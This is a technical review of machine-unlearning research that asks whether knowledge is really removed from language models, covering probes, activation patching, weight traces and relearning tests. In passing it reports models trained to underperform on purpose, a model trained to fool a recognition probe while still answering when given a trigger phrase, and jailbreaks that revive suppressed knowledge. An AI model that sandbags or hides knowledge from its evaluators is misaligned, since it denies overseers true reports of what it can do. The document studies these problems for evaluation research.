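Nobody can check whether knowledge is gone from a large language model's representations, so researchers compare outputs, which is a much weaker test. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models with identical outputs can give different outputs after a single training step on their final layer. Suppose one model multiplies a feature of 1 by a weight of 2, and another multiplies a feature of 2 by a weight of 1, so both output 2. Gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to the feature, so the output changes in proportion to the feature squared. A step that lowers the first model's output by 0.1 therefore lowers the second's by 0.4.

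In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), language models trained to match an ideal reference's behaviour kept latent capabilities that adversarial methods could bring out. Distillation, which trains another model to imitate the first one's outputs, discarded those capabilities. A model can therefore appear equivalent to the reference when their outputs are compared, yet fail a relearning test.

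The reference model also depends on what the developer leaves out of the training data. If the forget set is one biography of Stephen King, a model retrained without it will still retain the fact that he wrote *The Shining*, because thousands of other pages mention it. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing that biography's influence *untraining*. Correct untraining leaves the model as it is if the text added almost nothing to the model's knowledge. They reserve *unlearning* for matching a model trained without any examples of the subject.

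In practice nobody can list all those examples. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) studied requests for a model to stop reproducing songs and books when the requester does not know which documents support the behaviour. The forget sets they assembled by searching did not suppress the requested works selectively, and the effects varied widely between models and algorithms. A set built with knowledge of the evaluation nearly eliminated the requested passages but also suppressed many others that nobody had asked to remove.

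### Retraining can add what subtraction cannot

Suppressing a subspace assumes that the model learned something extra from the deleted data and that removing it leaves the reference model. Dolgova and colleagues prove that this can be false, however small the deleted part of the data is.

Their example is a small classifier with labels y = 1 or −1 and two clues in each input. One clue is a shortcut that always points to the right label. The other is the product of two input numbers. It agrees with the label on most examples but has the opposite sign in the group that the developer will delete. Dolgova and colleagues scale the numbers so that this second clue cancels out across the full dataset. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.01y on the other 99% and −0.99y on the 1%, so its average agreement with the label is

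0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A network trained on all the data relies on the shortcut and never learns to use the product. Without the 1%, the product always agrees with the label, and a network retrained on the remaining data learns to use it. The shortcut's strength relative to the product shrinks towards zero, because the terms that represent the product grow faster as they get larger, while the shortcut's weight does not.

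No projection can turn the original network into the retrained one. The original has zero strength along the direction that distinguishes the product, and projection can remove the shortcut but cannot add a missing feature. Training on random labels for the forget set also fails to produce the retrained network. In the 1% case, the ratio of shortcut to product ends at 49.5 instead of zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right ratio, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

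The exact cancellation is contrived, and it is hard to see which clue a set of articles about Stephen King would cancel in a model trained on much of the web. Dolgova and colleagues also tested real image classifiers. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, froze the hidden layers, and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers:

| Model | Accuracy on flowers |
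|---|---|
| Retrained without the 20 classes | 90.29% |
| Original | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning (best method) | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 85.61% |
| Random labels (worst method) | 75.46% |

The worst method scored about 15 points lower than retraining, though many of the eight methods did well on standard unlearning scores. Most of that loss must come from damage to features the original model already had, because the original scores within 0.6 points of the retrained model. Influence unlearning probably scores well because it hardly changed the model. The flower test is therefore better evidence of hidden damage than of missing new features.

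A direct comparison of features supports the theorem itself, since retraining added and removed features to a similar degree. Dolgova and colleagues also added the missing features to a model that one of the other methods had damaged. This restored most of its lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. It is unknown whether language models behave the same way when they lose knowledge of a person or a book.

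### Restoring the earlier predictions

Yang and Yeung propose a different target. The model should make the same predictions on the facts to forget as it did before learning them, and the same predictions on the facts to keep as it does now. They tested this on nine small open models, with five random seeds each, and built every reference by repeating the training without the facts to forget.

One of their restoration methods, *KL reversion*, trains the model's predictions on the forget set back towards those of the earlier model. Another, *task-vector negation*, trains a copy of the earlier model on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting change in weights. These are the approximate distances from the reference, measured as KL divergence:

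| Facts to forget | Restoration methods | Gradient ascent and NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 2–4 | 5–7 |
| TOFU authors, in Phi-1.5 | 0.1 | 0.7–1.2 |

Gradient ascent and NPO end up so far from the reference because they give an answer's probability no level to return to, not because they train on outputs. KL reversion also trains on outputs, but it does provide that level, which has to come from a copy of the model that predates the knowledge. Developers have such a copy if the knowledge came from fine-tuning, but usually not if it came from the original training.

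The distances are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem, because Yang and Yeung measured them on phrasings that also appeared in training. When they rephrased the facts, unlearned models that had seemed adequate in the first comparison had a loss 2.82 nats lower on the facts they were meant to forget than if they had never learned them. Each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. KL reversion failed this stricter test because it had restored the old predictions for the familiar wording without removing the facts. Methods that worked directly on the weights, including task-vector negation, removed the facts across phrasings but did more damage to the facts the models were meant to keep.

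Retraining also gives different results from run to run. When Yang and Yeung repeated it, nine in ten predictions on rephrased facts agreed to within 0.93 nats in the median model family and to within 2.92 nats in the noisiest. An unlearned model therefore cannot match the retrained reference more closely than two retrained models match each other.

Even good agreement on new phrasings doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers that were meant to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the models with this filter passed every test that used only outputs.

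### When suppression is enough

Equivalence to retraining is very hard to reach and to check, and some deployments may not need it. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression is sufficient in many commercial deployments, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge under the expected conditions of use. They prefer it to removal where it meets the practical requirement. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, because its users see only the answers and the company can correct a filter that fails.

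Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for equivalence to retraining. They object to using the name for other methods because of the guarantee it implies, but they agree that not answering is often enough when the goal is to control outputs. By their definition, most of the methods compared here are not unlearning, since NPO is suppression, RMU is obfuscation, and runtime edits are external filters.

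Suppressing a model's answers protects very little once its weights are released, because anyone can then read the hidden states or fine-tune the model. The knowledge must also be gone from the hidden states, but the relearning result for PARS suggests that even this may not be enough. Shankar and colleagues choose the standard according to the threat. They consider suppression enough against verbatim copying of protected text, ask for attenuation for personal data, and require equivalence to retraining for hazardous knowledge and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the training data).

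Ren and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The disagreement is largely about whether the attacker has the weights or can only send prompts to a monitored service. Whether suppression is enough for copyright also depends on the court, since the Munich order covered the model itself as well as its outputs.

When training data has given a model a general ability, the model's refusal to answer is also not enough to show that the knowledge is gone. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from another company's model. The developer could then make the model refuse every problem in that dataset, but the model could still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the data. Only a comparison with a model trained without the data would reveal this improvement.

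*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. It also distinguishes claims about a model from claims about a whole system. This matters to anyone who asks for erasure, because a company could remove a person from the weights and still answer questions about them from a search index connected to the model.

### Facts that a model can infer

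Removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without the number can still generate it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. More troublingly, even if the developer removes everything about a person, a user can supply that person's address and demographic details, and the model may infer a diagnosis from what it learned about similar people.

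Bogen and colleagues argue that this makes removal ill-defined for anything broader than a list of documents. To remove Spider-Man from an image model, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him, but photographs of people dressed as him would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove too much. Each choice gives a different retrained reference model, and the data do not determine which is right.

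Yoon and colleagues reply that the definition still works once the forget set is fixed. If the retained data supports an answer, the reference model will give it, and a correctly unlearned model should too. Anyone who still wants the model to withhold that answer is asking for a policy on what it may output. This reply is consistent, but it does little for a person whose diagnosis the model can infer from the retained data.

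A model can partly guess facts it never saw, as with the invented authors in TOFU. Yang and Yeung found that the official reference model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on answers about them, compared with around 8 on new questions made for comparison. The reference can partly guess the forgotten answers because the retained authors follow the same style. A developer who raised the loss on those answers to 8 would therefore be suppressing answers that a retrained model could have guessed. Yang and Yeung also prove that when the retained data may or may not allow a model to reconstruct a fact, a method that uses never-learned facts as its baseline cannot always determine the right amount of forgetting without access to the reference.

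## Can the forgotten knowledge still be read from the hidden states?

If a model's answers can't show whether it still knows who wrote *The Shining*, a tester can examine the hidden states the model computes while answering. Any such test can fail to detect knowledge the model still has, or give a positive result because the test itself supplied the knowledge.

### Comparing hidden states as a whole

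The weakest tests measure only how far unlearning has moved the hidden states. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs the same texts through two models. Within each model it records how similar the hidden states are for every pair of texts, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the two sets of similarities agree. Lee and colleagues turn CKA into a measure of erasure by calculating how much of the gap to the retrained reference has closed at each layer:

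erasure = [CKA(unlearned, reference) − CKA(original, reference)] / [1 − CKA(original, reference)]

If the original model's similarity to the reference is 0.90 and the unlearned model's is 0.95, half the gap has closed.

To check whether such measures track knowledge, Lee and colleagues used 30 models trained with TOFU's forget set and 30 trained without it. The AUROC is the share of pairs, one model from each group, that a measure ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and CKA reached only 0.648. A model's hidden states depend mostly on things other than the 20 invented authors in the forget set, so they can move towards or away from the reference for unrelated reasons. A measure based on Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, did little better at 0.712.

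Drift in the hidden states is better evidence that somebody edited a model than of whether the knowledge remains. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can use a model's word scores, or even its text, on prompts unrelated to the forget set to detect whether it has undergone unlearning. It also finds traces in the intermediate activations. These traces are evidence that the model is not equivalent to the retrained reference, which nobody edited, but they don't show whether the knowledge is gone.

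*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference-free test for image classifiers. The test splits the images to be forgotten into two random halves and uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion to measure how strongly the halves' activations depend on each other. Images the model was trained on together should show more dependence than images it never saw. The test repeats the measurement with 200 shuffles and checks whether the results look more like those for known training images or for unseen ones.

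On ResNet-18 classifiers retrained without 10% of CIFAR-10, the test sorted groups of 1,000 images into seen and unseen with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95, but on another network, AllCNN, it scored only 0.66. A private citizen would struggle to supply 1,000 examples. The test also detects whether examples were in the training data, not what the model knows.

### Reading words from the middle layers

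The *logit lens* looks for a particular answer. It applies the model's final matrix to hidden states from earlier layers:

scoreₗ(w) = u(w) · hₗ

If " Stephen" scores highly at layer 20 on a prompt about *The Shining*, the answer was available there, even if later layers suppress it. The lens is not trained, so the tester cannot introduce the answer through training. A version that read every model through the original model's final layer had an AUROC of 0.927 in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

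The lens relies on the middle layers representing a word along the same directions as the last layer, and unlearning can change those directions. Suppose the matrix row for the right word is (1, 0) and the original hidden state is (3, 0), which gives a score of 3. If unlearning rotates the hidden state to (0, 3), the score falls to zero, although later layers might be able to rotate it back. The lens can also give the right word a high score when the model lacks the knowledge being tested. For example, a model that never encountered a certain author may still give "fiction" a high score after "She writes in the genre of".

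Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, try to correct both errors with an audit called J-Access. Before applying the final matrix, they multiply the hidden state by a Jacobian, a matrix that records how small changes at that layer alter a much later hidden state, averaged over ordinary text. It is a linear approximation of what the layers in between do. They then use prompts that point to a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep those on which the unlearned model does not say it. A is the share of these prompts on which part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers they examine. The score compares this share with the shares for two other models:

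J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

If the name appears on 80% of prompts in the original model, 20% in the reference and 62% in the unlearned model, J-Access is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.7.

Across 398 public models unlearned on TOFU, the median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models scored significantly above the reference. The result held when Song and colleagues recalculated the Jacobian after unlearning, so a shift in the representations probably does not explain it. However, the main version of the audit tests only for names. It shows that most of these models still connect a question with the right author, but not that they could retrieve the author's birthplace or books.

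### Linear probes

A linear probe finds its own direction in the hidden states, so it does not depend on the final matrix. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a design from forensic psychology, in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and the examiner looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the tester records the hidden state x at the last token of each option. Over questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the probe's direction is

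v = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the wrong options)

On a new question, the option with the largest v · x counts as the one the model recognises.

This probe works well on models trained to underperform. It picked the right option on 85% of the questions that one such model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, got wrong because of that training. After RMU, the probe's accuracy on hazardous knowledge in Gemma fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. On Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO, where the baseline was also 35%. The drop was less complete on Zephyr 7B, from 91% to 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO.

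Dingeto treats a fall to the baseline as evidence that the knowledge is gone from the model, not just from its output. This is the most favourable internal result for RMU and NPO, but a narrower explanation fits it equally well. RMU pushes different texts towards the same point, so the four options become hard to tell apart at the layers the probe reads, regardless of what the later weights still store. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered recognition in biology from 91% to 68% and in chemistry from 76% to 51%, so part of any drop may reflect general disruption.

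A successful probe can also mislead, because it may be detecting something other than the fact in question. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) train a linear probe on a model's hidden states for several memorised passages, then test it on another memorised passage held out of the probe's training. The probe succeeds on every model they try, with a memorisation-specific gap of 0.19 to 0.35 across three architectures. It must therefore have picked up a general sign of memorisation, which shows that the model has memorised a text but cannot be used to reconstruct the text.

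### Probes that write out the answer

Choosing among four options requires very little information. Reisizadeh and colleagues set a harder task with *generative probes*, which have to produce the answer in words. Each probe is an output matrix that reads one layer, as in PARS. It starts as a copy of the model's own output matrix and learns to predict the answer token by token.

The probe is trained on 80% of the forget questions, for up to 50 passes through the data, and tested on the remaining 20%. For TOFU's 400 forget questions, that means 320 for training and 80 for testing.

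The probes recovered forgotten material from models whose outputs showed little of it. After unlearning the BBC articles in MUSE, most models reproduced little of the text word for word, yet probes on several layers continued the articles much more closely. On hazardous biology, an AI judge gave leakage scores of almost zero to the ordinary answers of the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models, but the probes produced substantial hazardous content from the same models' hidden states. On TOFU, models unlearned with nearly every method tested also leaked more from their hidden layers than from their output.

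RMU did especially badly, although linear probes had recovered little from its hidden states when Li and colleagues introduced it. The RMU model scored 31.2% on the multiple-choice version of the biology questions, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but the generative probes recovered more from it. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a method can ruin multiple-choice accuracy by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position, while leaving the rest of the text decodable. The hidden states below the three early layers that RMU trains are identical to the original model's, and above those layers a probe may be able to use the small differences that remain around the random target.

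These results show that the kind of gap the theorem allows between output and hidden states occurs in practice, but not that it arises the way the theorem describes.

### What the probe learned and what it read

A generative probe is itself a large model. For Llama 3.2 1B, which Reisizadeh and colleagues used on TOFU, the output matrix has about 260 million weights, and training adjusts them using 320 answers from the material the model is supposed to have forgotten. Testing on other questions prevents the probe from scoring well by repeating its training answers, but training could still raise its score in other ways.

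If the split is by question, most of the test questions concern TOFU authors whose other answers the probe was trained on. A probe that learns from one answer that a certain author writes historical fiction can use this when a test question is about the themes of her novels. It needs only a trace of her name in the hidden state, and the question contains her name. The probe also learns how TOFU answers are usually worded. The unlearned model's output layer gets none of this training, so the gap between the probe's score and the output's score overstates how much knowledge the model retained but did not output.

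Training the same probe on the retrained reference would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from knowledge the unlearned model kept. The reference has never seen the forgotten answers, so anything the probe gets right there comes from the probe's own training, clues in the question or good guesses. Suppose a probe answers 25% of the test questions from an unlearned model and 20% from the reference. Only the 5-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model kept something. If the probe answered only 2% from the reference, the difference would be 23 points, nearly all of its score on the unlearned model.

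Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original one but list no retrained reference among the models they probed. This control would be easy to add for TOFU and MUSE, but not for WMDP, which has no retrained reference. Without it, the probes are good evidence that unlearned models differ in how much they leak, since every model had the same kind of probe, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge any one model retained.

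Dingeto's baseline of questions whose answers the model never knew is a partial substitute. It shows how the probe scores when the model lacks the knowledge, but those questions may differ from the forgotten ones, for example by being harder or more obscure.

A probe can also fail to find knowledge that is still present. It may have had too few examples, read the wrong layer, or read one token at a time when the information is spread over several.

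### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues use the original model to read the hidden states instead of training a probe. That model learned the forgotten facts, so its later layers can already turn a suitable hidden state into the answer. Their *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS) uses activation patching, which involves copying hidden states from one model run into another and measuring what changes.

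The tester first gives the original model a question together with its correct answer and records s, the average log-probability of the key answer tokens, such as "historical fiction". The first stage runs the retrained reference on the same text and copies its hidden states at layer l into the original model, only at the positions that predict those tokens. The loss in log-probability is

Δ₁(l) = s(original) − s(original with the reference's states at layer l)

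A large Δ₁ means that the original model's hidden states at this layer contain information about the answer that the reference model's do not. The score uses only layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05.

The second stage does the same with the unlearned model:

Δ₂(l) = s(original) − s(original with the unlearned model's states at layer l)

If unlearning erased the knowledge at that layer, the copied states should hurt the prediction as much as the reference's did. If it erased nothing, they should do no harm. The score is the ratio of the two losses, averaged over layers with more weight on those that carry more of the knowledge:

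ratio(l) = Δ₂(l) / Δ₁(l), limited to between 0 and 1

UDS = Σ Δ₁(l) · ratio(l) / Σ Δ₁(l)

For example, with three layers:

| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Left out |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

UDS = (0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5

A model's score is the average over all questions, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference.

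The first stage has the control that the generative probes lack. The original model keeps its own hidden states for the rest of the text, and its later layers can recover part of the answer from them. The same is true when the reference's states are used, so Δ₁ already accounts for this effect.

Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models trained on only part of the forget set. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained without 10% of the set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. The results for the 3B and 8B models were similar.

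They then compared UDS with 19 other metrics. The 60 models trained with or without the forget set gave the AUROC. For stability, they used 150 unlearned models from eight methods, and for each metric kept those that were still useful and that the metric classed as unlearned. They compressed the weights to 4 bits, or fine-tuned the models on the forget set for one epoch. A stability of 1 means that compression left the metric unchanged, or that fine-tuning changed it as much as it did for the reference. These are five of the 20 metrics:

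| Metric | AUROC | Stability under compression | Stability under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth Ratio (outputs only) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The lead in AUROC over Truth Ratio is small, amounting to about 22 of the 900 possible pairs between the two groups of 30 models. It also does not show which metric best detects hidden knowledge, because none of those 60 models had gone through unlearning and none had hidden knowledge to detect. For models that may contain hidden knowledge, there is no independent record of what they know. The stability results are more informative. After one epoch of fine-tuning, Truth Ratio shifted much more in the unlearned models than in the reference, as one would expect if the knowledge had remained and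 only the outputs had changed.

Song and colleagues provide independent support. Their J-Access scores tended to fall as UDS rose, as expected (a rank correlation of −0.72), even though J-Access decodes words and UDS patches activations. Models with deeper unlearning were also more resistant to relearning. After fine-tuning, GradDiff and RMU models with a UDS of at least 0.97 regained no more than 2.5% of the forgotten answers, while shallow versions, with a UDS of 0.34 or below, regained about 70% to 80%.

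### Where patching and the logit lens disagree

Lee and colleagues describe a model trained with DPO to reply "I don't know". For the answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and UDS gave 0.209. The lens indicated complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13, but when the testers patched those hidden states into the original model, it could still produce the answer, and the erasure ratio never rose above 0.23. Both methods gave 0.254 at the last layer because only the final matrix comes after that hidden state, which makes the two calculations the same.

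Patching is more convincing here because it shows that the forgotten knowledge can be recovered from the hidden states, while the lens only failed to recover it. The results fit the rotation problem described earlier. The unlearned states had moved away from the directions that the final matrix reads, but the original model's remaining layers could still decode them.

A single average can also hide large differences between types of question. In one model trained on refusals without DPO, yes-or-no questions had a mean UDS of 0.624, but names, book titles, biographical facts and descriptions all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a kind of negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no, so this explanation is tentative, but the finding is a reason not to test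 unlearning with yes-or-no questions alone.

Without a retrained reference, a tester can skip the first stage and average Δ₂ over all layers. This simpler score ranked the 150 models nearly the same as UDS did (rank correlation 0.994). A developer can therefore use it to choose between methods, but not to decide when to stop, because they don't know what a model without the knowledge would score.

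UDS can also be too high. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a method that fills the hidden states with noise gets the same score as one that matches the reference exactly. RMU's random target could produce a high score this way, so a tester has to check separately that the model still works. The score covers the hidden states at the answer positions and does not directly measure what the weights could be retrained to do.

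The evidence is also narrow. Lee and colleagues used only TOFU and ran the whole comparison of metrics on a 1B model, using larger models only to check scale. It is unknown whether the score works for knowledge that a model absorbed from thousands of web pages, or for answers that take several steps of reasoning.

### Putting the original features back

Patching puts hidden states into a model that knows the answer. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do the reverse and put the original model's features into the unlearned one. They worked with a vision transformer pretrained on the very large image collection ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 to 40 features most specific to the class to be forgotten. Removing those features from the original model cut its accuracy on that class by 83 to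 99 points and barely affected the others.

To test an unlearned model, they run the same image through both models and change each of these features in the unlearned one to

f′ = f_unlearned + α · (f_original − f_unlearned)

The remaining layers of the unlearned model then classify the image. If it recognises the class again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed it. They tested 12 methods, including these four on the bird class of CIFAR-10:

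| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | After restoring layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn, which updates selected weights | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The test classifies the retrained model in the last row as one of the worst cases of suppression, even though that model is supposed to be the standard of success.

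Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Their retrained model started from the ImageNet checkpoint rather than random weights, and that checkpoint had learned general features of many kinds of object. Retraining on the other nine classes left those features in place. This explanation is plausible, and it matters for language models too, because TOFU's retain model also starts from a pretrained checkpoint.

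The test may also have supplied the concept. With α = 1, the formula would set each feature to its original value, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If a feature has the value 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, the restored value is 1 + 10 × 2 = 21, seven times the original. The injected features already contain the answer because they come from a model that had just recognised the bird in the same image. The retrained model contributes only the ability of its later layers to respond to them.

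Even this response is hard to interpret as recall. The retrained model never saw an example in which "bird" was the right label, so its classifier could not learn to connect bird features with that label. A very strong signal that resembles none of the nine remaining classes might lower all their scores and leave "bird" with the highest. Repeating the test with α = 1, with random features of the same strength, and on a model whose pretraining included no birds would help distinguish recall from this effect.

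The zero for EU-K is also hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues call it effective deletion, but if the reset affected the layers after the injection, those layers may no longer be able to use the original features. Jang and colleagues also caution that the features depend on the autoencoder's settings, and that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from randomly initialised models.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports a restoration test that adds a steering vector to the unlearned language model's hidden states. The vector is built from authors in the retain set, so it contains none of the forgotten facts. Some of the forgotten knowledge still returned, though recovery varied between languages. That knowledge must have been in the model already, so this test is better evidence of suppression than injecting the original features, which could supply the answer.

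### Looking for traces in the weights

All these tests depend on the prompts the tester chooses. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead examine part of the model's weights, the value vectors that the MLP blocks add to the hidden state. Multiplying a value vector by the final matrix gives every token a score, as the logit lens does for a hidden state. If the highest-scoring tokens for one vector include "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand", the vector probably promotes the concept of Harry Potter.

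Llama 2 7B has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded those that scored low on a simple measure, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's top tokens expressed a single concept, and inspected the best by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B.

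The test compares each vector before and after unlearning. One measure is the Jaccard similarity of its 200 top tokens, which is the number of tokens that the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. These are results for Llama 2 7B, where the last two columns measure how closely the new answers match the model's original ones:

| Method | Similarity of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
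|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, which edits chosen MLP layers | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent and NPO changed the answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost unchanged. Hong, Zou and colleagues also found the value vectors effectively unchanged in their 2024 restoration experiments. In the last row, damaging one vector, less than 0.001% of the model's weights, made the answers about the concept diverge by about half and hardly affected other answers. This did not remove all the knowledge, so other weights must hold part of it.

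The model can still use an intact concept vector. When Hong and colleagues gave the GradDiff model an automatically optimised jailbreak prompt, the average coefficient on the concept vectors rose from 2.14 to 3.51, which is higher than the original model's 2.50 on ordinary questions.

An unchanged vector does not prove that the model will ever use it. A method could block every route that activates the vector but leave its contents alone, and the method would then fail the trace test whether or not the block could be undone. This may explain RMU's 0.999, since RMU usually trains only a few early layers and the Llama concept vectors lie in layers 12 to 27. A method could also overwrite the vector but miss copies of the knowledge in attention blocks or other MLP vectors. Hong and colleagues therefore present a changed vector as necessary but not sufficient for thorough unlearning.

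Their selection also favours famous concepts that have a clear vector of their own. They acknowledge that rarer knowledge may be stored less visibly, so the test is of little use for checking whether a model has forgotten a private citizen.

### When training includes the test

Training a model against one of these tests can make the forgotten knowledge harder for that test to detect without removing it. When Song and colleagues added a training penalty on the words that the Jacobian lens could read, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55. But UDS hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.76, and the share of forgotten answers that returned after relearning rose from 28% to 39%.

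Dingeto found the same weakness in linear probes. A model trained to defeat the recognition probe lowered the probe's score to the level of unknown questions, even when the tester refitted the probe to the new model. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given its trigger phrase.

PARS is open to the same suspicion because it trains a model against generative probes, so the failure of such a probe on a PARS model is a result the training aimed to produce. A test not used in the training, such as UDS with a retrained reference, would give much better evidence of whether the knowledge had become harder to reach.

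## Does the knowledge return when the model is trained further or asked differently?

A probe can detect only what a prompt brings into the hidden states. Suppose unlearning has changed the early layers so that they no longer recognise the name Stephen King. The later MLP blocks may still store the titles of his novels, but a question about him no longer activates those blocks, so the titles don't appear in the hidden states. For example, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that linear probes recover little from RMU models, although jailbreaks still work on them. To find out what the weights still store, a tester has to train the model further or vary the question.

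### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start with a definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed it, the weights should look the same whichever year is the true one. For an answer Y, original weights θ and an unlearning procedure U,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

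1. Collect facts that give no clue to one another, and split them at random into a large set T and a small set V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning only made the model withhold facts of this kind, training on T should undo the withholding and restore V as well. If unlearning removed the facts, training on T cannot restore V, because T contains no information about V. The split therefore prevents new learning from being mistaken for recovery.

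Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. They unlearned with GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, using settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Their measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

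The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on these three kinds of fact. That slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the dates until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T brought back most of the forgotten dates.

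They checked the test with invented people and random birth years, so learning T could not help with V. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, and some of the excess over the 25% expected by chance comes from reporting the best of several runs. They also built a model that certainly still held the facts, by training the first half of its layers on the birthdays and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 35%, and training on T then raised it to 83%.

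One result on the birthdays favoured unlearning. When Llama 3 learned them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the ordinary way, the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, little better than guessing, but it remained high for RMU. Knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Since models learn about TOFU's fictional writers by fine-tuning, success on TOFU may not carry over to removing knowledge of Stephen King. Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, though.

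A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not uncover V. The test also needs hundreds of independent facts, so it doesn't work for a general ability such as programming or for a single private citizen.

Some newer methods resist relearning much better. Xiao and colleagues applied the test to cybersecurity questions on which Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and training on T returned it to 54.6%. Their best variant, which steers unlearning away from the directions that relearning reverses fastest, lowered the score to 25.9%, and training on T raised it to only 31.6%. This variant left the MMLU score almost unchanged. PARS resists relearning less consistently across measures. After Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a model unlearned with PARS on some of the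 BBC articles, it scored 61% lower at continuing them word for word than a model unlearned with a rival method designed to withstand relearning, but only 19% lower on questions about them.

### Relearning from harmless text

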